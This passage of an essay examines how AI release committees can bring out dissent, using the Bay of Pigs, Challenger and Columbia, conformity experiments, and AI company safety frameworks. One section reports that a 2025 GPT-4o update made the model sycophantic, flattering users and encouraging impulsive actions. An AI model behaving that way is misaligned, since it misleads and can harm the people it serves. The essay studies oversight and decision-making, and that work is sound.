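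Schlesinger opposed the invasion but said little in the meetings, and in his memoir he reproached himself for his silence. Kennedy asked for his opinion after the meeting on 4 April. In a memorandum to the president the next day, Schlesinger apologised for not having given "a properly ordered answer" and argued that the world would hold the United States responsible however Cuban the operation looked. He also wrote that Castro was presumably too strong to fall to a single landing, so the fighting would drag on and the United States would come under pressure to intervene step by step until it sent in the Marines. He fairly presented the case for going ahead as well, and concluded that the risks of the operation "slightly outweigh" those of abandoning it.

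Kennedy therefore had a reasoned dissent in writing twelve days before the landing. The other advisers had not heard Schlesinger present it in a meeting, where they might have connected it with what they knew. Schlesinger considered the evidence for an uprising inconclusive, and the Chiefs had written in February that without an uprising or reinforcements the beachhead would eventually fall. The two opinions combined made a much stronger objection than either alone, but Schlesinger had based his case mainly on politics and the Chiefs theirs on military feasibility.

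No rule about speaking would have brought out some facts, because the advisers did not know them. Kennedy and other senior officials had gained the impression that if the landing failed, the brigade could carry on as guerrillas, but the CIA had given it no guerrilla training as a unit. On 19 April, with the beachhead collapsing, Lemnitzer told Kennedy that it was time for the men to turn to guerrilla warfare. He was surprised when Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, said they were not prepared to do so. Because Lemnitzer had believed this fallback existed, he had no reason to object beforehand that it was missing.

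### The appeal that nobody made

The most damaging silence may have come the night before the landing. The exiles' bombers had attacked Cuban airfields on 15 April but destroyed only a few planes, and a second strike was due at dawn on the 17th. Rusk recommended cancelling it because the cover story was failing at the United Nations, and Kennedy agreed. Bissell and General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, warned Rusk that this could endanger the landing. Rusk offered to let them put their case to the president, but they declined.

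That morning, Castro's remaining aircraft sank a supply ship carrying the brigade's ten-day reserve of ammunition and drove another aground. The Taylor report attributes the ammunition shortage partly to the cancelled strike, and criticises the failure to take the issue to Kennedy and explain the likely military consequences forcefully enough. No one can be sure the strike would have saved the brigade, and Taylor's own group disagreed about what air superiority might have achieved.

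Bissell and Cabell had expert knowledge, a specific objection and an invitation to appeal to the decider, which is more than most dissenting advisers can hope for, but they did not appeal. According to the State Department's summary, they believed there was no point in pressing the matter that far. The Chiefs could not have appealed, because nobody had told them of the cancellation.

### Kennedy's remedy

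Kennedy was angry with his military advisers at first. Later that summer he told his military aide that he had not known enough to ask the right questions, and that the Chiefs should have volunteered their opinions.

Kennedy's remedy was to make volunteering advice part of the Chiefs' job. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 55* (NSAM 55), dated 28 June, Kennedy (1961) told them that they were responsible "both for initiating advice to me and for responding to requests for advice". He expected this advice to reach him "direct and unfiltered", and wanted them to present the military side of a question without reserve or hesitation. He also regarded them as "more than military men" and expected them to help fit military requirements into the wider situation. After that, a Chief could no longer treat a subject as out of bounds merely because it was partly political. Much of the memorandum's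 wording came from a recommendation by Taylor's group.

The memorandum was less helpful to a Chief who disagreed with the others. If only the chairman or a single Chief attended a meeting, that officer had to represent "the corporate judgment" of them all. So the president could hear the Chiefs' unfiltered collective advice without learning that one of them thought it was wrong.

It's hard to tell how much difference NSAM 55 made. Kennedy appointed Taylor as his personal military representative the same week, which suggests he did not intend to rely only on the Chiefs' new duty to speak. Even with that duty in writing, relations between the Chiefs and their civilian superiors remained awkward into 1962. They improved after Taylor became chairman that October, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis, but Poole considers the improvement "temporary and personal, not institutional and permanent".

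### The American law since 1986

Congress later wrote a more precise rule. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 made the chairman the principal military adviser and rewrote section 151 of Title 10 of the United States Code (10 U.S.C. 151), which governs the advice of the Joint Chiefs. The section deals separately with two situations:

- **Advice on request.** If the president, the National Security Council or the defence secretary asks the members for advice on a particular matter, they must give it, individually or collectively.
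- **A member's own advice.** A member who disagrees with the chairman's advice, or wants to add to it, may submit a separate opinion to the chairman. The chairman must then present it at the same time as the chairman's own advice. The chairman must also set up procedures to ensure that such opinions do not unduly delay the chairman's advice.

The second provision fixes the weakness in NSAM 55 by letting a single member get a disagreement to the president without first persuading the others. It also prevents a dissenter from delaying the process with an unfinished opinion. OpenAI's rule against filibustering addresses the same danger but gives the dissenter nothing in return.

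A release committee could copy this provision almost word for word. The biosecurity adviser would give her objection to the chair, who would have to send it to the decider with the committee's recommendation. The release timetable would not be extended to give her time to finish writing. She would need to read the chair's recommendation first to know whether she disagrees with it.

The law would not have solved the main problem of 1961. It allows members to volunteer a dissent but does not require them to. It does require the chairman to pass on other members' disagreements, but the officer who withheld his objection on 4 April was the chairman himself, and that rule does not cover his own doubts.

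### Whether groupthink explains the silence

*Victims of Groupthink* (1972), by the psychologist Irving Janis, made the Bay of Pigs a famous example of groupthink. Janis used the term for the tendency of close-knit groups to let the wish to agree overpower realistic judgment of the alternatives. Members suppress their doubts, take the others' silence for support, and so come to believe that everyone agrees. Some become "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome opinions. Janis relied heavily on Schlesinger's memoir, in which Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took Schlesinger aside and told him not to push his objections because the president had made up his mind. Mann's reply to Lemnitzer had much the same effect.

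Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist, re-examined the case in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), using records and recollections unavailable to Janis. He concluded that Kennedy's political calculations explain the decision better than a wish for harmony among his advisers. Kennedy had campaigned on a hard line towards Castro, and cancelling the operation would have left him with a brigade of angry exiles who could tell the press that he had lost his nerve. In Kramer's account, Kennedy understood much of the criticism but gave more weight to the political damage of cancelling.

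In *Ships in the Night*, Gleijeses (1995) drew on newly declassified documents and interviews with participants from the CIA, the White House and the State Department. He argues that Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion because the CIA and the White House assumed they were speaking the same language when they were "speaking in utterly different tongues". He thinks Kennedy's inexperienced staff, his campaign rhetoric and the CIA's hubris also contributed, but are not enough to explain the decision.

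These explanations call for different remedies in the design of a committee. If Janis is right, a duty to state a view should help a lot, since each doubter would discover that others had doubts too. If Kramer is right, it would help less, because a decision-maker who already knows the objections can still prefer to go ahead. If Gleijeses is right, the advisers should focus on making their terms and assumptions explicit.

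Groupthink fits Schlesinger fairly well but explains the Chiefs' silence poorly. They were not part of a close-knit circle around Kennedy. They were considerably older than the new civilian leaders, had little in common with the president and suspected his staff of trying to sideline them. They kept quiet largely because of what they believed about their role and about whether the decision was still open. Fulbright's speech, Rusk's opposition and Schlesinger's memorandum also show that Kennedy heard serious objections before he went ahead, which supports Kramer. The misunderstandings over "fair", the Chiefs' preferred site and the guerrilla option are the kind of failure Gleijeses describes. A rule that only encouraged people to speak up would have left most of them in place.

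### Three designs for a release committee

Suppose the biosecurity adviser thinks a new model's tests were too easy, but the agenda covers only whether the model's scores are below the company's threshold.

If advisers only answer questions, an adviser who is asked about the scores confirms that they are below the threshold, and the committee moves on. This rule keeps meetings short and stops people from talking at length about subjects they know little about. But it relies on the chair to know where the problems are, when the experts are on the committee because they know more than the chair, a difficulty President Kennedy had in 1961.

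If advisers may volunteer opinions, a safety expert can point out that the tests were too easy. Whether she does will depend on how confident she is, what happened to the last person who objected, and whether she thinks the decision is still open. Objecting also identifies her as the person holding up the launch. Lemnitzer, Bissell and Cabell all had some opportunity to press an objection with the president and chose not to.

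If every adviser must state a view, an adviser who doubts the biology tests doesn't mark herself out as a troublemaker by speaking. To hide her doubts, she would have to mislead her colleagues or give an evasive answer, which most people find harder than keeping quiet.

Requiring advisers to state a view helps most when only one of them has a doubt, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an adviser with a serious doubt mentions it 20 per cent of the time if she may volunteer it, and 90 per cent of the time if she must state a view. If she alone has the doubt, the requirement raises the committee's chance of hearing it by 70 percentage points. If three advisers independently have the same doubt, the chance rises from 49 to 99.9 per cent, a gain of about 51 points. The gain is larger for the lone doubter because nobody else would raise the doubt if she stayed silent. On a small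 committee with one specialist in each field, most technical doubts will probably be held by only one adviser.

A duty to state a view also has drawbacks. A cybersecurity expert may have nothing useful to say about pathogens, and a chair who counts her polite "no concerns" as an endorsement will overestimate the support for the release. Over many launches, the statements can become a formality. The committee can reduce both problems by limiting the duty to each adviser's own field, accepting "I don't know" as an answer, and leaving everyone free to comment on other fields.

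The wording of the duty also matters, because the Chiefs did state a view in February 1961. The duty could require an adviser to give a probability, name the assumption her judgment depends on most, and say which option she would choose. These requirements would have made Gray's 30 per cent and the Chiefs' preference for Trinidad much harder to miss. Probabilities can seem more precise than they are, but readers can at least compare them and ask why they differ.

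### Appointing a critic

Some organisations try to guarantee disagreement by assigning one member to argue against the proposal, a practice Janis recommended. This devil's advocate does not have to be brave, because everyone knows that the chair assigned the role.

In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which someone sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone argued for it as an assigned devil's advocate. The group either knew that the advocate agreed with the position, knew that she disagreed with it, or did not know what she thought. The sincere dissenter led the other members to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did. In their work that year, they also found signs that an assigned critic can lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

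The advocate who agreed with her assigned position was sincere too, so apparently the assignment itself weakened her effect. One possible reason is that people can't tell how much someone playing a role believes what she is saying, and so feel less need to reconsider their own position.

The experiments are a limited guide to release committees. The participants did not have years of expertise in the problem, or a launch or career at stake, and a group that produces more and better ideas may still make the wrong decision. Still, the findings are a good reason not to substitute an appointed critic for people who actually disagree. If the chair knows that the biosecurity adviser has doubts about a launch, it makes more sense to give her time to prepare and present them than to ask a colleague who supports the launch to argue against it.

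An appointed critic can still be useful when nobody on the committee has doubts. She can look for assumptions the others haven't examined, as somebody should have done with the belief that the Bay of Pigs brigade could switch to guerrilla warfare. The chair should then describe her work as a check on the argument, so that the decider doesn't mistake it for real dissent.

### Asking and telling at OpenAI and Anthropic

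Companies face a similar choice about whether management must inform the board unprompted or only when asked. Under the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, the board was to receive appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask". The 2025 version drops this phrase and relies on the SSC's "visibility" and its power to demand reports.

The directors' formal powers are no weaker under the new wording, but directors now have to take more of the initiative. They may have to suspect that an adviser objected to a release before they can find out. The practical change could be small, because leadership briefs the SSC on major releases and "visibility" might include a regular supply of documents. But the framework no longer contains an explicit promise that directors will receive the documents without asking, and a busy part-time director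 is in a worse position than Kennedy was to know which questions to ask.

In February 2026, Anthropic used the opposite method and asked every person in a group for a judgment. It had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out. According to the system card, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software, and none of the 16 believed it could.

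The survey had an advantage over an open invitation to comment, because nobody had to volunteer an opinion. It also asked about a specific ability and a specific period, so the answers are much clearer than "fair". But it could reveal little else. An employee might have thought that the model would never replace a junior researcher but would double the speed of the senior ones, which could be just as dangerous. She would have answered no, and the company would have counted her among the 16 who saw no problem with the threshold.

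There were also only 16 respondents. If Anthropic had drawn them at random from a large research staff, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with up to 17 per cent of the staff believing that the model could be such a replacement (1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17). More respondents would narrow this range but would not correct an error they all shared. The respondents work for the same company, use the same tools and have an interest in the company's success.

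A company that uses such a survey could easily add two open questions, one on what the respondent would have asked instead and one on what worries her most about releasing the model. The first question would have given the Joint Chiefs an easy way to mention Trinidad.

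## How the question is put and how silence is counted

Even when a committee asks every adviser for a view, the wording of its question can hide an adviser's doubt. An adviser who thinks the tests were too weak to tell whether a model is safe would answer no to both "Has anyone shown that this model is dangerous?" and "Has anyone shown that it is safe?" The committee would release the model after a no to the first question but hold it back after a no to the second.

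The wording of the question put to the committee sets the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The committee also has to decide how to count members who say nothing, and under a rule or habit of tacit consent, it counts them as agreeing. Chairs often make both choices without noticing, in the phrase they use to close a meeting.

Suppose again that the harm would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, so that any chance of it above one in 1,000 justifies holding the model back. Suppose also that the evidence is consistent with a chance anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Nobody can then show whether the chance is above or below the limit, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The company can't release the model if it has to prove safety, but it can if the objector has to prove danger.

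An adviser can have a good case for delay without proving that the model is dangerous. In a simplified version of the example, the chance is either one in 10,000 or one in 100. Holding the model back is then the better choice if the higher figure has more than about a 9 per cent chance of being right (0.09 × 1/100 + 0.91 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/1,000).

OpenAI's written policy puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe, since the company commits not to deploy a model rated High until the safeguards are sufficient. NASA's procedures in 1986 also required proof of readiness, but the people applying them overlooked that requirement in a single evening.

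### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber-like O-rings were supposed to seal the joints of its booster rockets, but one joint leaked and hot gas burned through the booster's wall. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, often called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the discussion from participants' testimony.

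NASA normally required each contractor to certify in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready, and higher-level officials then reviewed the certificates. In the last days before a launch, managers relied more on people to report problems on their own initiative. On the afternoon of 27 January, with a very cold night forecast, they asked the launch management team to review the situation and call if any problems arose.

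Thiokol's engineers did come forward. At about 8.45 p.m. they began presenting their data by telephone to NASA managers at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. The forecast temperature for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said that a cold O-ring would be harder and slower to move into place. He later compared this to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence was a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Gas had leaked past the first ring in both boosters and left jet-black grease behind it. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the colder flight showed much more leakage. When asked to quantify his concern,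 he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get data on the rings' resilience since October.

Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. That was the lowest O-ring temperature in the company's flight experience, and nobody had calculated that a seal would fail just below it.

NASA's managers challenged the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, argued that the joint would still have one effective seal and that the new data did not change the existing case for flying. An O-ring had also worked at 30°F (−1°C) in two tests, though in a test device, not an actual joint. Mulloy objected to creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without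 it.

Thiokol's managers left the call for a planned five-minute break that lasted about thirty minutes. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, told the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol had asked for the break.

About ten engineers and four managers took part in the private discussion. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson put a pad in front of the managers and sketched the joint, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the leaks, but both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided among themselves without polling the engineers.

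Lund later testified about why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready, he explained, but that evening it had to prove to NASA that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He realised only days later that the roles had switched.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Even on the fatal flight five of the seals held, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly had evidence that the cold made a failure more likely, and people who foresee an accident rarely have stronger evidence than that.

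### How silence became a unanimous position

At about 11 p.m. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, came back on the line and said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol now recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle projects manager, asked whether anyone disagreed or had further comments, and nobody spoke.

The people who kept quiet had different reasons. Boisjoly believed that managers had the right to decide after hearing the engineers, and saw no point in repeating himself. Robert Ebeling, who had called the engineers together that afternoon, agreed with the objectors but didn't confront the managers, according to the Online Ethics Center. Ten years later he said he should have done more. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan quotes another engineer who thought afterwards that he should have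 done everything in his power to stop the launch, but was not "of that grade structure".

Reinartz already knew that the silence did not mean agreement, because McDonald, who was in the room with him, had argued for a delay while Thiokol was off the line. On the line, McDonald had only asked his colleagues to consider a point of Hardy's about the second O-ring, and Hardy had taken this as support for launching. After the call, McDonald said he would not want to be the one to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. He was told that it was not his concern, but that his points would be passed on as advice.

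Around 11.30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. At about 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried but that the matter was now settled. Lucas testified that he understood this to be "a unanimous position". He was certain he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the official above him, learned of the dispute before the launch.

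Ice on the launch tower led to a similar misunderstanding that morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that flying was safe. Rocco Petrone, who headed Rockwell's shuttle division, had wanted NASA to understand that the company considered the launch unsafe. But Aldrich noted that Rockwell's representative "did not ask or insist that we not launch". Rockwell apparently assumed that refusing to vouch for safety was enough to stop a launch, while NASA was waiting for an explicit objection.

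The Presidential Commission found Rockwell's position on the ice ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for appearing to require proof that the launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident. Donald Kutyna, an air force general on the Commission, said that at the few launch conferences he had attended, the question was "go or no-go", and "maybe" was not an answer. Petrone replied that much depended on how the question was raised.

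### Vaughan's objection to the simple story

After years of studying NASA's documents and the interview transcripts, Vaughan concluded that the accident was a mistake by people who were mostly following the rules. She had begun her research expecting to find the misconduct this evidence seems to suggest, with reckless managers overruling careful engineers.

In her account, engineers and managers had jointly accepted O-ring damage on earlier flights, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced the risk assessments that justified flying with that damage. Each successful flight became a precedent for accepting more damage on the next one, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. If she is right, the burden of proof had been shifting onto objectors for years before Lund noticed. NASA and Thiokol already classed damaged O-rings as an acceptable risk, so an objector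 had to show why this launch was different.

Vaughan also points out that the public hearings gave a one-sided picture. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference, only the seven who opposed the launch testified. Boisjoly told the Commission that no engineer in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching, but that some people had since said they would support the decision. The engineers who stayed silent therefore probably included supporters of the launch as well as opponents. Lucas heard that everyone agreed, and Rogers later described Thiokol's engineers as opposed "almost to a man". Both descriptions assigned opinions to people who had not expressed any. If Reinartz had asked each engineer by name, he could have told Aldrich roughly how the engineers were divided.

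Boisjoly was angry when he read the draft of Vaughan's book and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." In his essay *Ethical Decisions*, he blames the managers' private discussion, which he considers unethical. Vaughan's theory explains the people who went along with the launch better than the two who kept arguing against it. It doesn't excuse the four managers for not asking the engineers what they thought of the new recommendation.

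### Columbia and the photographs that nobody took

On 16 January 2003, during the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and hit Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) published its report that August.

Engineers spotted the impact on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. The CAIB counted three requests for them. The head of the group that analysed the launch film made the first on 17 January, and a manager at a NASA contractor made the second four days later on behalf of his engineers. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, also asked by e-mail whether the crew would inspect the wing, and never received an answer. NASA's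 managers declined to request the images.

Linda Ham chaired the team that managed the mission. When the team discussed the foam on 21 January, she said that it was "not really a factor during the flight" because there was not much they could do about it. She was more interested in whether NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after earlier foam losses were good, and in an e-mail that day she called them "lousy". The CAIB inferred that she was already thinking about the next mission, which NASA might have to delay if the reasons were not good enough.

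Ham's framing made it hard for the engineers to say they did not know how bad the damage was. If nobody could repair the wing, finding out did not seem urgent. Nobody at the meeting asked her how she knew that nothing could be done.

The engineers also faced a heavy burden of proof. At the review before the previous flight, NASA had accepted a rationale for flying despite foam losses. As the CAIB noted, anyone who now argued that foam threatened the shuttle's safety would contradict the outcome of the programme's most rigorous review, in which many of the same people had taken part. To make that argument convincingly, the engineers needed the images to find out exactly where the foam had hit, but managers who saw no danger had little reason to request them.

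Without images, the engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. Its developers had validated it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the protective tiles. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the model had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris. They never fully explained these assumptions to Ham's team.

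Ham later said that no formal request for images had reached her, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). Transcripts of the team's meetings support part of her account. Spaceflight Now reported that the team never discussed the images and unanimously accepted the reassuring analysis after only a few questions. It also reported that, according to e-mails released later, some mid-level engineers were still worried about re-entry the day before the landing. The managers agreed so easily partly because the people who disagreed were not in the meeting.

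NASA has since adopted a formal procedure for dissent. A release committee could avoid the same problem by letting an adviser order a limited test without first showing what it will find. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can ask for a deep dive into a model's capabilities, but a single member who wanted one would have to persuade the others or the chair.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

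AI companies face the same problem when an expert's impression conflicts with good test results. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release the update. Automated test results generally looked good, and a comparison between a small number of users given the update and other users suggested that those who had it liked it. But some of the expert testers who try out each model before launch had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for that.

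OpenAI then asked itself whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch, and later called this the wrong decision. Framing the question this way put the burden of proof on the testers, because it gave their reports less weight as evidence than the scores. If OpenAI had asked what might explain the testers' impression, it would have had no answer, and therefore a reason to keep looking. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers.

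OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as possible reasons to block one. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when the metrics looked good, so a tester's objection could stop a launch without supporting metrics. However, OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides whether their objection is serious enough.

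It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept this promise in its 2026 releases. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers' concerns were about security, and even before the GPT-4o episode OpenAI treated some safety problems as reasons to block a launch. It would be a clearer sign if testers disliked how a model behaved and OpenAI held it back even though it did well on every metric. The company could make its promise easier to check by publishing the testers' main reservations about each model and its response to them.

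### Why a committee can't disprove every doubt

A committee that had to disprove every doubt would almost never release anything. According to Vaughan, more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters for how serious a failure would be. Suppose that before each launch, the engineers responsible for each part had an independent 1 per cent chance of having an unfounded worry. If any one worry could stop the launch, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would go ahead (0.99^700 ≈ 0.0009). An AI model has no comparable list of parts, but testers who spend long enough with any model will find something odd about it.

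NASA's managers also had reasonable objections to Thiokol's recommendation. Officials said they had not accepted it because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Gas had leaked on a warm flight too, and Mulloy feared that a limit of 53°F could keep the shuttle on the ground until April. McDonald wanted a delay, but he understood why NASA disputed that limit.

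Hindsight makes these objections hard to judge fairly. Boisjoly is famous because the O-rings failed, while worries that came to nothing are mostly forgotten. OpenAI's account also omits how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, and without that figure nobody can tell how reliable their unease is.

But this is an argument against letting any doubt block a release until someone disproves it. It doesn't justify making the objector prove danger. NASA had required proof of readiness and the shuttle still flew, though launches were often delayed and the same booster engineers had once caused a two-month delay.

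A committee can instead divide the burden. The adviser has to say what she observed, how it could lead to harm and what evidence would change her mind. The people who want the release then have to answer her with evidence, or the decider has to accept the risk explicitly. Boisjoly had done his part by giving a physical mechanism, citing an earlier flight that fitted it and describing the missing data. The GPT-4o testers offered much less, enough to justify OpenAI spending a few more days with the model but not shelving it indefinitely.

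The evidence the adviser needs should also depend on the stakes. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, although some users may already have acted on bad advice. No company can recall published weights, so weaker evidence should be enough to justify delaying their release.

### Wording the final question

The wording of the chair's last question before a decision can undo a sensible rule on the burden of proof. None of the cases above compares different wordings, so the judgments in the table are inferences from what went wrong in those cases.

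| Final question | What it lets an adviser say | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Any objections?" | An open objection to a decision that already sounds settled | The chair can't distinguish agreement from fear, resignation or inattention. |
| "Can anyone show that the model is unsafe?" | That she has proof of danger | An adviser with a serious but unproven doubt has to answer no. |
| "Are you go or no-go?", put to each adviser by name | A clear yes or no | It leaves no room for conditions, and the committee must agree beforehand that "maybe" counts as no-go. |
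| "Has the evidence shown that the risk in your field is below our limit?", put to each adviser by name | "Yes", "no" or "I can't tell" | A cautious adviser can answer "I can't tell" every time. |
| "What would you need to see before you supported this release?" | A condition, such as a further test or a narrower release | Advisers may ask for more than the company can do in a reasonable time. |
| "Did anything about the model bother you that the tests don't measure?" | An impression she can't yet explain | Many such impressions will turn out to be harmless. |

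Asking advisers for their impressions is most useful a week or two before the decision, while there is still time to investigate the answers. At the final meeting, the chair can ask each adviser by name whether the evidence has shown that the risk is low enough, and ask anyone who doesn't say yes what she would need to see. The chair should report anyone who is absent or says nothing as not having answered. Written procedures that treat a missed deadline as approval should also count it as no answer.

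A biosecurity adviser who distrusts the biology tests can't show that the model is dangerous, so she would probably keep quiet if the chair asked only for objections. If the chair asked about the evidence in her field instead, she could truthfully say that she can't tell, because the tests measured knowledge and she is worried about the practical help the model could give in a laboratory. The decision-maker would then learn that she isn't satisfied and what kind of test might change that.

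## Who speaks first and how the chair's view spreads

Even if the chair asks each adviser by name, those asked later have already heard the earlier answers. Suppose four members of a release committee have said a new model is ready. The chair then turns to the biosecurity adviser, who had planned to say the biology tests were too easy, but she says she agrees with the others.

She may have changed her mind, reasoning that if four competent people saw no problem, perhaps she misunderstood the tests. Or she may still think the tests were too easy but not want to be the person who holds up the launch. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called these two effects informational and normative influence in a 1955 paper. Economists usually call the informational kind herding.

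An adviser who hides her disagreement out of fear sounds the same to the decider as one who has changed her mind, but the remedies differ. An anonymous vote after the discussion would help the frightened adviser, because nobody could trace the answer to her. The adviser who changed her mind would give the same answer anonymously, so to learn her original judgment, the chair has to collect it before she hears the others.

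An adviser can reasonably change her mind when others may know more. But her own evidence then drops out of the discussion, and later speakers may count her agreement as another independent opinion.

### Five experts and a first speaker

Suppose five experts have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and each is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If the chair collects their views separately and follows the majority, the chance of a correct decision is the chance that five, four or three of them are right:

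0.7^5 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 ≈ 0.837

If everyone follows the first speaker, the committee is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single expert. It also looks far more certain than it should, because every vote is five to nothing. Five independent experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time would all agree only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5 + 0.3^5). A committee that is unanimous at nearly every launch therefore has easy decisions, relies on shared evidence, or has members who copy each other.

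Sensible advisers might state their own view unless the earlier speakers' evidence outweighs it. The second speaker's evidence is as good as the first's, so she says what she thinks. If those two agree, the third should go along with them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's agreement, so she is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third speaker is in the same position as the first.

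Under this rule the five experts are right about 81.9 per cent of the time, less than 2 percentage points below the figure for separate views. The loss is much bigger on a large committee. A majority of 15 separately collected views would be right about 95 per cent of the time, but 15 experts speaking in turn would reach only about 84 per cent, because a cascade usually starts within the first four speakers. Adding more people to a committee that speaks in turn therefore improves its accuracy very little.

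These figures assume that the experts make independent mistakes, but members of a release committee mostly read the same report, and a misleading benchmark in it may mislead them all. In the extreme case, the five experts are always right or wrong together, and the majority is right 70 per cent of the time however the chair collects their views. If they depend on the same evidence in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right about 77 per cent of the time. Such a committee would gain more from giving one adviser the raw test transcripts, or a different test, than from changing the order in which five people comment on the same summary.

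### Experiments on conformity and cascades

Solomon Asch showed that people will sometimes agree with a group even when the right answer is obvious. In the experiments described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), a student in a small group matched the length of a line to one of three others. The rest of the group worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student replied. The 123 students gave the wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of those trials, although about a quarter of them never gave in. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time.

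Students made only about a quarter as many mistakes when one other person in the group answered correctly. Mistakes also fell sharply when one person disagreed with the majority by choosing a line even further from the correct length. So an adviser who raises a mistaken objection to a release may still make it easier for a colleague to raise a sound one.

Some of the students who gave in told Asch they had decided they must be wrong. Others had kept their opinion but did not want to spoil the experiment. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate these reasons by repeating the task with people who sat behind partitions and answered anonymously. These participants made fewer mistakes than people who answered face to face, but more than people who judged alone, so fear of standing out seems to explain only part of the conformity.

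Asch's students were strangers with nothing at stake and no chance to discuss what they saw. Conformity on his task has also declined in the United States since the 1950s, according to a meta-analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996). His percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an adviser with years of expertise would give in. The effect of an ally is probably more relevant to a committee, where the first person to disagree may be one of several who have doubts.

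In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran an experiment on inference that involved much less social pressure. They chose one of two urns at random. One urn contained two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other contained two marked "b" and one marked "a". Six participants each saw one ball in private, and the experimenters put it back before the next draw. The participants then guessed in turn which urn it was, and everyone heard the guesses. A correct guess earned $2.

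Each ball had a two-in-three chance of indicating the right urn. If the first two people named the first urn, a third person who drew a "b" still had odds of two to one in favour of that urn, and should have ignored her own ball. Cascades like this formed in a little over 70 per cent of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. Some settled on the wrong urn, because the first two people both draw a misleading ball one time in nine, and everyone after them can then reason correctly and still give the wrong answer.

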